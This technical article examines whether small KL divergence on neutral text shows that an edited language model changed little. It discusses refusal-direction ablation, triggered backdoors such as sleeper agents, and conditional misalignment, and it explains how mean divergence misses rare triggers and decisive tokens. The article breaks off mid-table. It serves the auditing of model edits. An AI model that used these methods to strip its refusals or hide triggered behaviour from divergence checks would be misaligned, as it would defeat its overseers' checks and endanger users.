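# Small output divergence alongside large behavioral change in edited language models

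## What divergence measures, and the edits that put it in doubt

A chat model can stop refusing harmful requests almost entirely while its loss on ordinary web text barely changes. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed one direction from the internal activations of Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%, while its loss on web text rose from 2.348 to 2.362.

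An edit is any deliberate change to a trained model's weights or activations, including fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). People who edit a model usually want to know whether they changed more than they meant to. One check that takes little compute is to run the original and edited models on text unrelated to the edit and measure how far apart their predictions are, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers disagree about how much a small value proves.

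### From probabilities to a divergence

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that, given the text "So long and thanks for", assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The network produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To write a reply, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two models with the same distribution after every possible text would therefore behave identically, which is why comparing distributions is a natural substitute for comparing behavior.

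Let P be the original model's distribution after some text and Q the edited model's distribution after the same text. The KL divergence of the edited model from the original is

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the log-ratio between the two probabilities. It is never negative, equals zero only if the two distributions are identical, and has no upper limit. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

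Suppose, for a small example, that only three tokens are possible and that an edit moves a tenth of the probability from "all" to "your":

| Next token | Original (P) | Edited (Q) | P ln(P/Q) | Q ln(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.1079 | −0.0925 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| your | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.0386 | 0.0461 |

The two right-hand columns give different totals because KL divergence is not symmetric. The forward direction, with the original model first, weights each token by how often the original model would produce it, and the reverse direction weights it by how often the edited model would. The two can differ widely when an edit introduces something new. If the original model gives a token a probability of one in a million, and the edited model raises it to one in a hundred while keeping the other tokens in the same proportions,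 the forward divergence is 0.010 nats and the reverse is 0.082. Reports on edited and compressed models mostly give the forward direction. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, chooses it to study how far compression disturbs the original model's decisions. The forward direction is less sensitive than the reverse to an edit that may have planted a new behavior.

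A small KL divergence limits how much the token probabilities can have changed at the position where it was measured. By Pinsker's inequality, the total probability of any set of tokens can have risen or fallen by at most the square root of half the divergence. In the example, this limit is 0.139 and the true shift is 0.10. A divergence of 0.1 nats, the maximum Arditi and colleagues allowed on harmless prompts, allows a shift of up to 0.22. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that for small changes to a model's activations, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a divergence a hundred times smaller reflects a change only ten times smaller.

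### Why a gap in loss is a different quantity

The figures 2.348 and 2.362 at the start are cross-entropy losses, the average negative log-probability a model gives to the actual next token in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) class perplexity and accuracy as capability metrics, which score one model against a text or an answer key. They class KL divergence as a distance metric, which compares one model with another. People who edit models often report a change in loss as though it were a distance, which is correct in one case.

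That case is text sampled from the original model. The edited model's expected loss on such text is then

$$-\sum_i P(i)\ln Q(i)=H(P)+D_{KL}(P\|Q)$$

where H(P), the entropy of P, is the original model's expected loss on the same text. Subtract it and what remains is exactly the KL divergence. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) draws the corollary for perplexity: the original model's perplexity, multiplied by the exponential of the KL divergence, gives the changed model's. In the three-token example the loss rises from 0.8018 to 0.8404, a gap of 0.0386 nats, and perplexity goes from 2.23 to 2.32.

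Human-written text follows a different distribution, R. The gap in loss is the divergence of Q from R minus the divergence of P from R. This gap depends on whether the edit moved the model toward or away from that text, so it can be zero or negative for an edit of any size. Suppose that in human-written text "all", "the" and "your" follow the phrase 65%, 20% and 15% of the time. The edit makes "all" less likely and "your" more likely. These changes nearly cancel out in the average loss, which falls by 0.004 nats, while the divergence between P and Q is still 0.0386.

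Something like this cancellation happens in real models. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-likelihood for each token of a Wikipedia corpus after compression and found what looked like symmetric noise around the original values. They observe that symmetric noise of any size leaves perplexity unchanged, while generated text gets worse as the noise grows. They offer the noise as an analogy for compression, not a proven account of it. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from 13 chat models. Loss on web text fell for six of them and rose for seven, but loss on replies written by the original models rose for all 13. The rise in loss on those replies is not quite a KL divergence, because the original models wrote them by taking the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. Perplexity also separates good edits from bad ones less sharply than KL divergence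 does. In *ApexQuant* (2026), which compares ways of storing a model's weights at lower precision, methods that varied by 8% in perplexity varied by a factor of 3.5 in KL divergence.

So a nearly flat loss on web text is weaker evidence than a small KL divergence on the same text.

### The choices behind a reported figure

A sentence such as "the KL divergence was 0.05" is incomplete until its author settles several matters.

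- Which inputs. Editors mostly use neutral inputs: ordinary text or harmless prompts, unrelated to what they set out to change. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), a comparison of tools for removing refusals, uses 100 harmless instructions. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which edits models so that they no longer recite memorized passages, uses random contexts. Figures from different texts compare poorly. Felicio took 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models and counted how often the most probable token changed. Among pairs of copies that clearly differed on this count, KL divergence put the wrong one ahead in 0.2% of cases when model and text were the same, and in 8.1% when the model was the same and the text was not. Fine-tuned models were outside that study.

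- Which token positions. Work on refusal removal commonly reads only the first token of the reply. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, likewise read the distribution at the end of the query, and list among their limitations that this misses longer-range features of a generated answer. Others score every token of a fixed text by teacher forcing, in which both models see the same preceding tokens at each step, whatever they would have written themselves. Neither method follows the edited model into text of its own making, where one changed token can lead to a different reply.

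- With or without the chat template, the markers that tell a chat model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Arditi and colleagues left the template off for web text and applied it for instructions, noting that some chat models behave poorly without it. Before any edit, Gemma 7B had a loss of 5.975 on the web text, a perplexity of roughly 390, against 2.336 on templated replies. The texts differ as well as the format, but a reading taken where a model already predicts so badly is a doubtful guide to its conduct in conversation.

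- Mean, median, high percentile or maximum. If a model diverges by 5 nats at one position in a thousand and nowhere else, the mean is 0.005, the median zero and the maximum 5. Felicio found that on math word problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, a few tokens carry most of the divergence, while on natural text it is spread more evenly. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tried the mean, the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles among 14 variants of the measurement, and none of them could rank lightly compressed models by benchmark score. That result limits what a change of statistic can be expected to repair. It concerns compression, though, and an edit aimed at one behavior may concentrate its effect in a way that rounding the weights does not.

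- Per token or per response. Divergences add up along a reply. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, over replies sampled from the original model, a reply of 300 tokens accumulates 3 nats, and the same edit can look negligible or large depending on which number its author prints.

- Numerical precision. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), every method of calculation that returned a finite answer agreed to within 0.1% for heavily compressed models, whose divergence was between 0.1 and 1 nat. For two lightly compressed models, converting the logits to a coarser number format first put the reported values off by 31% to 124%, and one averaging setting returned zero for both. Readings far below 0.1 nats need this check before anyone interprets them.

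### Three edits and one inference

Three kinds of edit give the strongest reasons to doubt a low reading.

The refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's activations whose presence leads the model to refuse. Arditi and colleagues find it by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Directional ablation removes the component along that direction from every activation, so the model complies with requests it would otherwise have refused.

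A backdoor is a behavior that someone trains or edits into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, "sleeper agent" models write sound code unless the prompt names a certain year. If the tester doesn't already know the trigger, a neutral sample of text will almost never contain it, so the behavior is unlikely to appear.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code. Because the change extends far beyond the training data, it may be visible on neutral inputs. In some models, however, it appears only when the prompt resembles the training data or shares a cue with it. This variant, called conditional misalignment, is much like a backdoor.

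All three matter to anyone who edits a trait or a value, for example to make a model less flattering or more cautious. Such an edit can cause spillover, a change in behavior outside the inputs or traits it was meant to affect. Someone who edits a single fact can check for spillover by testing the model on other facts. Liu and colleagues, who work on factual edits, define preservation as how closely the model's behavior after the edit matches its behavior before, on queries the edit should leave alone. It is harder to list what to test after editing a trait, which can show up in tone, in judgment or in what the model adds unprompted. KL divergence on neutral inputs is attractive because the editor doesn't have to guess where a change will appear.

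Used this way, the measurement serves as a spillover alarm. People take a high reading as a sign of spillover, and often take a low reading as a sign of none. For example, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* treats lower first-token divergence on its harmless prompts as the mark of a "more surgical" edit, one that removes refusals and disturbs little else. A low reading is even less informative when the editor has selected for it. Arditi and colleagues discarded candidate directions whose removal moved the first-token distribution on harmless prompts by 0.1 nats or more, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) chose its edits to newer models under a similar ceiling, so low divergence on those prompts was a requirement for selection.

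A high divergence means that predictions changed on the inputs tested, though not necessarily for the worse. In the compressed models that Nikolić and colleagues studied, KL divergence tracked how many answers differed from the original model's, but only weakly tracked whether the differences were improvements. A low divergence means that predictions changed little, on average, at the positions tested, and behavior can still change a lot elsewhere. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose agreement with narcissistic statements stayed about the same after an intervention, so its benchmark score did not move, yet the character of its written responses was entirely different. The benchmark recorded a single-token answer and not a full distribution, so KL divergence at the same position might have picked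 up more, but it would still have covered only one token of a long reply.

Researchers disagree about what low divergence shows. Some treat it as evidence that an edit changed only what was intended, because an edit that disturbs other behavior should disturb ordinary predictions too. Others hold that a low average shows little about safety, because the inputs that matter are rare or missing from the sample. A third view is that divergence should be computed on sensitive inputs where the unwanted behavior could plausibly appear. A fourth is that no divergence figure is enough by itself, and that editors also need other tests, such as direct trials of the model's behavior or inspection of its activations.

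## The view that divergence is a sound alarm for spillover

Pinsker's inequality supports those who trust a low divergence reading. It applies to whole responses as well as to single tokens, so if an edit has barely changed the distribution over responses to a prompt, it has barely changed the model's behavior on that prompt.

### The guarantee for a single prompt

Let P and Q now be the original and edited models' distributions over complete responses to one prompt. Let B be the set of responses that show some behavior, such as refusing, and let p and q be its probability under the original and the edited model. Sort every response into one of two bins, B and everything else. Sorting throws away detail, so it can only lower the divergence:

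$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;D_{KL}(P\|Q)$$

For two outcomes, the left side is never less than 2(p − q)². Therefore

$$|p-q|\;\le\;\sqrt{D_{KL}(P\|Q)/2}$$

The argument works for any set B, so the limit covers behaviors that nobody thought to test.

| KL divergence over the whole response | Largest change in the probability of any behavior | Highest probability of a behavior the original model never shows |
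|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.224 | 0.095 |
| 2 nats | 1.000 | 0.865 |

The middle column gives the limit from Pinsker's inequality. At 2 nats that limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares with Pinsker's, only lowers it to 0.93. The right-hand column solves the two-bin inequality directly with p = 0. This form is always at least as tight as Pinsker's, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that its advantage is largest when probabilities are small. At 0.02 nats, a behavior that the original model shows 1% of the time can rise to about 4.4%, where Pinsker's inequality would allow 11%. That is a small change for most purposes, but a new kind of harmful reply in 2% of answers would be serious in a widely used product.

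The inequality also implies that a large change in behavior requires a large divergence. If an edit cuts the chance of refusing a particular prompt from 95% to 1%, the divergence over responses to that prompt must be at least 4.2 nats, so measuring it would reveal the change. The guarantee also holds for averages over prompts. If the mean divergence over a population of prompts is 0.02 nats, the overall rate of any behavior in that population changes by at most 0.10.

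However, people who edit models seldom measure divergence over whole responses, and the totals can be large. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examined 48 fine-tuning settings and found that most ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the base model. Even at 0.02, a 100-token reply reaches 2 nats, at which point Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much behavior can change. Divergence at the first token is easier to keep small, but a small value there limits changes only in what that token determines, such as whether the reply opens with an apology. For long replies, the case for using divergence as an alarm has to rest on evidence that small divergences go with small changes in behavior.

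### From stored answers to distributions

People who edit single facts took up KL divergence because the usual test worked badly. In that test, they ask the edited model questions the edit should not affect and compare its output with stored answers. Liu and colleagues tried this on Llama-3 8B Instruct before any edit, with 2,000 questions from a standard dataset. The model's answer agreed with the stored one for only about a third of the questions. Even in that third, its most probable tokens matched the stored answer exactly only 0.5% of the time, because a correct reply can take many forms ("MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology"). In the other two thirds, it still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly when given the preceding ones, because "Institute of Technology", for example, is a likely continuation of "Massachusetts" whatever the question.

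The main experiment used MEMIT, a method that writes many facts into a model's weights at once and includes a penalty to protect unrelated facts. It made 2,000 edits at several penalty strengths, the weakest 10,000 times smaller than the strongest. Exact-match accuracy on unrelated questions stayed between 22.2% and 23.8%. A more lenient score, the share of questions on which the model prefers the old answer to the newly inserted one, fell from 89.7% to 87.1% as the penalty weakened. Judged by these two scores alone, the penalty would have seemed hardly to matter, but KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552 nats. The edited model's most probable next token matched the original's for 95.4% of the questions under the strongest penalty and for 74.1% under the weakest.

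Liu and colleagues therefore argue for continuous measures that compare the edited model with the original. They use KL divergence as a baseline but prefer the overlap between the two models' most probable tokens, which is easier to interpret because it is a percentage. They also ranked ten editing methods on two datasets. The two rankings agreed fairly well under KL divergence, with a Kendall correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings), and hardly at all under the stored-answer scores, at 0.28 and −0.09. The experiments show that KL divergence responds to how much an edit disturbs the model, as measured by the strength of a penalty on internal change.

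Other editing work measures side effects in the same way. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports KL divergence and token overlap alongside accuracy. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which edits models that take both text and images, converts the divergence into a score between 0 and 1. The score compares the model after each edit with the model just before it, so a long series of edits could move the model far from its original state while every score stayed near 1. *KLOD* (2026) raises this concern about accumulation and builds an editing method around preserving the distribution over non-target tokens.

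KL divergence also serves as a penalty during training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that keeping KL divergence low on earlier data prevented forgetting better than continuing to train on that data with the usual loss. Researchers have used similar penalties to suppress emergent misalignment.

### Leakage outside a declared scope

Much of the empirical case for treating divergence as a sound alarm comes from *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026). In the paper's scheme, a developer declares before training the region of inputs where an edit is supposed to change the model's decisions. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can redraw the region afterwards. Leakage is the share of inputs outside the region on which the edited model decides differently from the original. Measuring leakage doesn't require knowing the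 correct answers, and a change for the better also counts.

Usama and Qadir used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. They took a model's decision to be the option letter it gave the highest probability. The edits adapted models to medical or legal questions, taught them to file science and technology news under business, or inserted 400 false facts. The training methods included LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights), full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and dedicated fact editors. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. To measure how many decisions change without an edit, they reran each original model with a different batch size, which slightly alters the rounding. This changed 0.4% to 1.2% of decisions.

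The LoRA edits far exceeded this floor. Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that the medical, legal and policy edits changed were inside the declared scope. The table shows the results outside that scope for one training run of each edit on the two main models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B.

| Edit and model | Decisions changed | Switched between right and wrong | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
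| Medical, Qwen | 9.9% | 7.7% | +1.1 points |
| Medical, Llama | 15.9% | 12.6% | +0.8 points |
| Legal, Qwen | 9.5% | 7.4% | +0.2 points |
| Legal, Llama | 15.6% | 11.8% | −0.5 points |
| News policy, Qwen | 21.8% | 18.0% | −10.5 points |
| News policy, Llama | 30.5% | 23.7% | −11.0 points |

The damage from the policy edit was visible in accuracy. For the medical and legal edits, 7% to 13% of decisions switched between right and wrong, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points across all runs.

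KL divergence did reflect these changes. Across 256 trained variants, mean divergence on out-of-scope inputs had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with leakage (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was between 0.96 and 1.00 within each model, so the result does not come from pooling different models. Mean divergence predicted leakage to within a factor of about 1.4.

Usama and Qadir also use Pinsker's inequality to derive a limit for each input. Suppose the original model's preferred option is more probable than the runner-up by g. For another option to overtake it, the probabilities of those two options must together move by at least g, so the KL divergence at that input must be at least g²/2. A lead of 0.2 can disappear at 0.02 nats, whereas a lead of 0.9 needs at least 0.405 nats. Leakage therefore cannot exceed the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the divergence reaches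 g²/2. In the experiments, this limit on leakage was typically about twice the observed value and within a factor of 4.6 of it for every variant, though the proof does not guarantee that it will be this close.

Divergence and decisions agree partly because these tests compute both from the same distribution over option letters, at the same token, so a large change in one usually means a change in the other. A more demanding check measured divergence on separate questions from the same pool, and its correlation with leakage on the audit questions was still 0.92. This supports using a sample of traffic to predict behavior on more traffic of the same kind.

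Stronger evidence comes from reducing the divergence on purpose. Usama and Qadir penalized KL divergence from the original model on unlabeled out-of-scope questions, a method they call anchoring. Leakage from the policy edit on Qwen fell from 21.8% to 1.6%, and the edited model still filed as many science articles under business as it had without anchoring. Part of the original leakage arose because the options always appeared in the same order, so the model had learned to favor a letter. With the options shuffled during training, anchoring still cut leakage from 7.9% to 1.8%. They could then certify that leakage was below 5% for most anchored edits, using a few hundred to a few thousand unlabeled questions.

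The mean is less dependable when leakage is small, which is where an editor most needs it. Variants with mean divergence between 0.01 and 0.03 nats had leakage from 1.4% to 5.2%. Among variants with less than 6% leakage, the correlation between leakage and mean divergence dropped to 0.74, while the correlation with the limit computed input by input was still 0.89. The mean does worse because it ignores which inputs the divergence falls on, and a small shift flips a near-tie but not a confident decision. A guaranteed limit computed from the mean alone was typically eight times the true leakage, and for 53 of the 256 variants it was 100% or more.

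Overall leakage can also hide a change concentrated in one group of inputs. One anchored edit, trained only on false facts, changed 5.3% of Qwen's out-of-scope decisions. It changed 89% of decisions on questions about other subjects that shared a relation with the edited facts. These questions made up 3.6% of the traffic, and without them leakage was 2.1%. MEMIT changed only 4% of decisions on these questions when it inserted the same facts. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring any group of inputs that matters and testing it separately, but an editor cannot test a group they have not thought of. One main complaint of those who distrust the alarm is that averages dilute such changes.

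### Whether a reading carries over to other inputs

An alarm on neutral inputs is useful only if it also warns of changes on inputs that nobody measured. Usama and Qadir's evidence on this is mixed. When they anchored on multiple-choice questions from outside their pool, leakage fell to between 1.8% and 6.7%, nearly as low as with questions from the pool, so changing the subject did little harm. Changing the format did much more harm, since penalizing KL divergence on replies to general chat instructions left leakage at 8.4% to 30.0%, hardly better than no penalty. Training may not have fully satisfied that penalty, so this is weaker evidence than a low measured divergence on chat text would have been.

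Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems by reinforcement learning. Its leakage on multiple-choice questions was 3.4%, low enough to certify at 5%. But 36.3% of its short written answers to unrelated factual questions changed in substance, against a floor of 5.9%. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions lowered this only to 29.4%, and adding written questions to the anchors lowered it to 12.3%.

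Research on forgetting gives this view more support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, then measured how much its performance fell on unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence from the original model on the new task was the best predictor of this loss, explaining 71% of the variation. The figure was 96% in a small image classifier, where they could run training to completion. For that classifier, they also constructed the labels that solve the new task with the least possible divergence, and a network trained on those labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Divergence measured on one set of inputs therefore predicted changes on quite different ones, but it was measured on the inputs the edit was meant to change, not on neutral text.

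Later studies found a looser relation between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and cases where more divergence did not mean more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderate on one dataset and often negative on a biomedical one, but each correlation was based on only six runs. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear relation for models trained by evolution strategies and none for models trained by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The GRPO runs included a penalty that kept the models near the original, which may have left too little variation for a relation to appear. These studies all measure forgetting as lost benchmark performance, so they could miss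 changes in behavior that leave a model's abilities intact.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, give a mathematical reason to expect an edit on a few examples to affect other inputs. The simplest illustration is a linear model, whose output on an input x is θ·x, where θ is the model's weights. Gradient descent changes the weights by Δ, a linear combination of the fine-tuning inputs. The output on any other input x then changes by Δ·x, which is zero only if x is perpendicular to Δ. If the evaluation inputs vary along all the directions that the fine-tuning inputs span, some of their outputs must change.

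Awasthi and colleagues call the degree of this sharing tangent-space overlap. Let K be the average of xxᵀ over the evaluation inputs, and let γ² be the smallest value of vᵀKv for any unit vector v in the span of the fine-tuning inputs. Spillover, which they define as half the mean squared change in output on the evaluation inputs, then satisfies

$$\text{spillover}=\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}K\Delta\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\gamma^2\|\Delta\|^2$$

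Δ has to be large enough to fit the new examples. For a neural network, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights take the place of the inputs, and the result holds up to constant factors as long as the weights stay close to their starting values.

In experiments on linear models and a small network with one attention layer, spillover increased with the overlap. Penalizing weight movement kept the weights closer to their original values, but large overlap still produced large spillover. In one series of tests, spillover grew as the evaluation inputs moved farther from the fine-tuning examples.

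This favors the alarm over the common check that the weights have barely moved. It also gives some support to the intuition behind the alarm, but only conditionally, because γ depends on which inputs the evaluator chooses. If neutral text overlaps little with the edit and another class of inputs overlaps a lot, divergence on neutral text can be low while spillover on the other class is large. The theorem also assumes squared error and a small fine-tuning set, and its bound weakens as that set grows. Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming the mechanism in real language models needs a more detailed study.

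### Open-ended replies and refusals

Conversation is harder to audit than multiple choice. Usama and Qadir collected replies to 2,000 ordinary chat prompts and had another language model judge whether the substance had changed. They did not check that judge against human ratings. Rerunning the unedited model with a different batch size changed the substance of 11.4% of Llama's replies and 21.4% of Qwen's. Edits without anchoring changed 40% to 51% of replies, and anchored edits changed 23% to 36%. Neither the unedited model nor any edit could be certified at 5% or even 10%.

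This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which applies to responses drawn at random from a model's distribution. These replies came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. When two tokens are nearly tied early in a reply, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen and alter the rest of the reply. The chat result is therefore poor evidence that KL divergence misses real changes. But it does mean that comparing replies one by one cannot confirm a low KL divergence, because the noise is larger than the effect an editor wants to rule out.

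Refusals were much steadier. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical edit changed 1.4% to 2.1% of decisions to refuse or comply, while rerunning the original model changed 0.3% to 1.0%. Anchoring made no measurable difference. Most of the changes in Llama were toward refusal. These results are reassuring about a benign medical edit, but Usama and Qadir did not run the refusal test on edits that target safety.

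Their survey of ten publicly available fine-tuned models included one such edit, a version of Qwen2.5 7B whose declared purpose is to remove refusals. It changed 6.1% of decisions on the multiple-choice questions, the fewest of the ten, compared with 14.1% for a model adapted to Russian. Its accuracy rose by 0.3 points. The questions contained no harmful requests, so these results did not measure whether the model still refused such requests.

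## The view that low average divergence shows little about safety

People who distrust mean divergence as a safety alarm would have expected the refusal-removing model in Usama and Qadir's survey to change few multiple-choice decisions. Their argument is largely arithmetic. The mean weights each change by how often it occurs, which has little to do with how harmful it is. A large change in behavior can barely move the mean if it occurs only on rare inputs, at a few tokens or in rare outputs, or if it tips choices that were already close.

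### Rare inputs

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger. On that prompt, the edited model's responses diverge from the original's by 20 nats, and on all other prompts the two models are identical. The mean divergence is 20/100,000, or 0.0002 nats, but the change on the trigger prompt is drastic. With the edited model first in the divergence formula, the divergence is 20 nats if the edited model always gives a reply that the original would give about once in 485 million attempts.

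Testing more prompts helps only slowly. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include at least one with the trigger is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. A 95% chance requires roughly 300,000 prompts. If the smaller sample includes one, the mean divergence is still only 0.002 nats, though the maximum would reveal the change. If the sample includes none, no statistic computed from it can reveal the change, because the two models made identical predictions on every prompt.

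Backdoors are the obvious example of a change that low average divergence can hide, but other changes can be hidden in the same way. Most sets of neutral prompts contain no requests for help with a crime, so the average would not reflect a change in how the model handles them. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a way of training reasoning models to handle harmful requests more safely, and compares the trained model with the base model token by token. Divergence was high on safety prompts, in both the reasoning and the final answer, and very low on general prompts. The low figure is fair evidence that the training preserved general reasoning. But a tester who saw only that figure could not have known that the model now treated harmful requests differently, or whether it treated them better or worse.

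### A few decisive tokens

If an edited model diverges from the original by 5 nats at one token of a 500-token reply and nowhere else, the mean divergence per token is 0.01 nats. That token may be the point where the edited model begins to comply instead of refusing. Once a reply has started to comply, both models may continue it in the same way, so the other 499 tokens add nothing to the total.

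Some real edits come close to this pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions of it that had learned mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning. In solutions written by the trained models, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) from the original model was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Taking a small fraction of tokens from the trained model while the original model wrote solutions recovered the gain in accuracy. The gain disappeared when a similarly small number of the original model's tokens were put into the trained model's solutions.

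The experiment doesn't show a safety failure, because these edits improved a skill and the team measured them on the task they were meant to change. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, changed many more positions, so not every edit behaves this way.

Small divergences at each token add up over a response, and *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses this property to limit how far a whole response can depart from a reference model. At 0.018 nats per token, a 300-token reply reaches 5.4 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to limit the change in behavior. Cutting refusals on a prompt from 95% to 1% requires 4.2 nats, or only 0.014 nats per token over the same length, so a per-token mean could look small even on harmful prompts.

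Agents raise a similar problem, since one action can determine which situations come next. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that developers should compare the situations a trained agent reaches as well as the actions it chooses in each. They used flawed rewards to train agents on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and to train a language model. Penalizing divergence in the situations reached gave better results on the true objective than penalizing divergence in actions, the usual method.

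### Rare outputs

On a given prompt, a model might perform a harmful act once in a million replies. If an edit raises this rate to once in a thousand and leaves the other replies in their old proportions, the expected number of harmful acts over a million uses rises from 1 to 1,000. The forward divergence is 0.001 nats, and the reverse is 0.006.

The forward divergence comes almost entirely from the slight loss of probability among ordinary replies, so it is close to the act's new probability, however rare the act was before. The reverse divergence also depends on that earlier rarity. If a rare act's probability rises from p to a much larger but still small q, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the act's contribution to the reverse divergence as approximately q ln(q/p).

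One of their examples shows that the forward and reverse divergences can differ greatly. They searched for a token sequence that a reward model would score highly and found one with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 Chat. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 Chat would have a reverse divergence of 13.35 nats and a forward divergence of 0.010. The reverse divergence can therefore be large even when a model only occasionally does something that was practically impossible before. But this sequence was about as improbable as random tokens, and a harmful reply in fluent English is usually far more probable.

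Other divergences put more weight on rare outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues favor chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. When an output's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, chi-squared divergence is about 1.0, compared with 0.006 for reverse KL.

Pinsker's inequality limits changes in probability, but average harm can still grow if some outcomes are vastly worse than others. Suppose the original chance of a loss greater than t is 1/t². Raising the chance of a loss above one million from one in a trillion to one in a million adds about 1 or more to the average loss, with a KL divergence of only about 0.000013 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, can rise by any amount while KL divergence approaches zero. This cannot happen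 for light-tailed quantities. They were studying errors in reward, and the two reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so their result shows how average harm could grow, but they did not measure whether it does.

### Close calls

Changing the probabilities of two options from 55/45 to 45/55 produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats in either direction. If the model samples its replies, each option's probability changes by ten percentage points, but under greedy decoding the answer reverses every time. The divergence needed to reverse the answer falls quickly as the probabilities get closer to even, and going from 50.5/49.5 to 49.5/50.5 produces only 0.0002 nats.

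Near-ties between candidate tokens can also make an unedited model behave differently from one run to the next. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran a reasoning model and three retrained versions of it twice, with greedy decoding and the same recorded settings. A version retrained for safety gave unsafe responses 3.0 percentage points more often than the original model in one run and 5.5 points less often in the other. At most one response in a hundred was identical between runs. The others typically matched for the first 390 to 522 characters and then differed, as one would expect if a rounding difference had changed a single token. Latif and colleagues therefore based their main results on eight sampled responses per prompt.

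### The directions that a test leaves free

Rare inputs and rare outputs have a common mathematical description. Let u be the change in a model's weights. KL divergence is zero when u is zero and can't go below that, so for small changes the first-order term vanishes and the divergence grows with the square of the change:

$$D_{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,u^{\top}F\,u$$

F is the Fisher information, the average of ggᵀ over the measured prompts and the original model's responses to them, where g is the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the weights. This makes uᵀFu the average of (g·u)², and g·u is approximately the change in a response's log-probability when the weights change by u. If moving the weights in some direction hardly affects the probabilities of the responses that the original model tends to give to the measured prompts, uᵀFu is small for that direction, and the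 weights can move far along it with little increase in the measured divergence.

In a simple example, a model chooses between a harmful and a harmless reply. The log-odds of the harmful reply are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input x₁ is 1 on every prompt, and x₂ is 1 on one prompt in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Both weights start at zero, so each reply has a probability of one half. The diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix F are 0.25 for w₁ and 0.000025 for w₂.

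| Change in weights | Mean divergence | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
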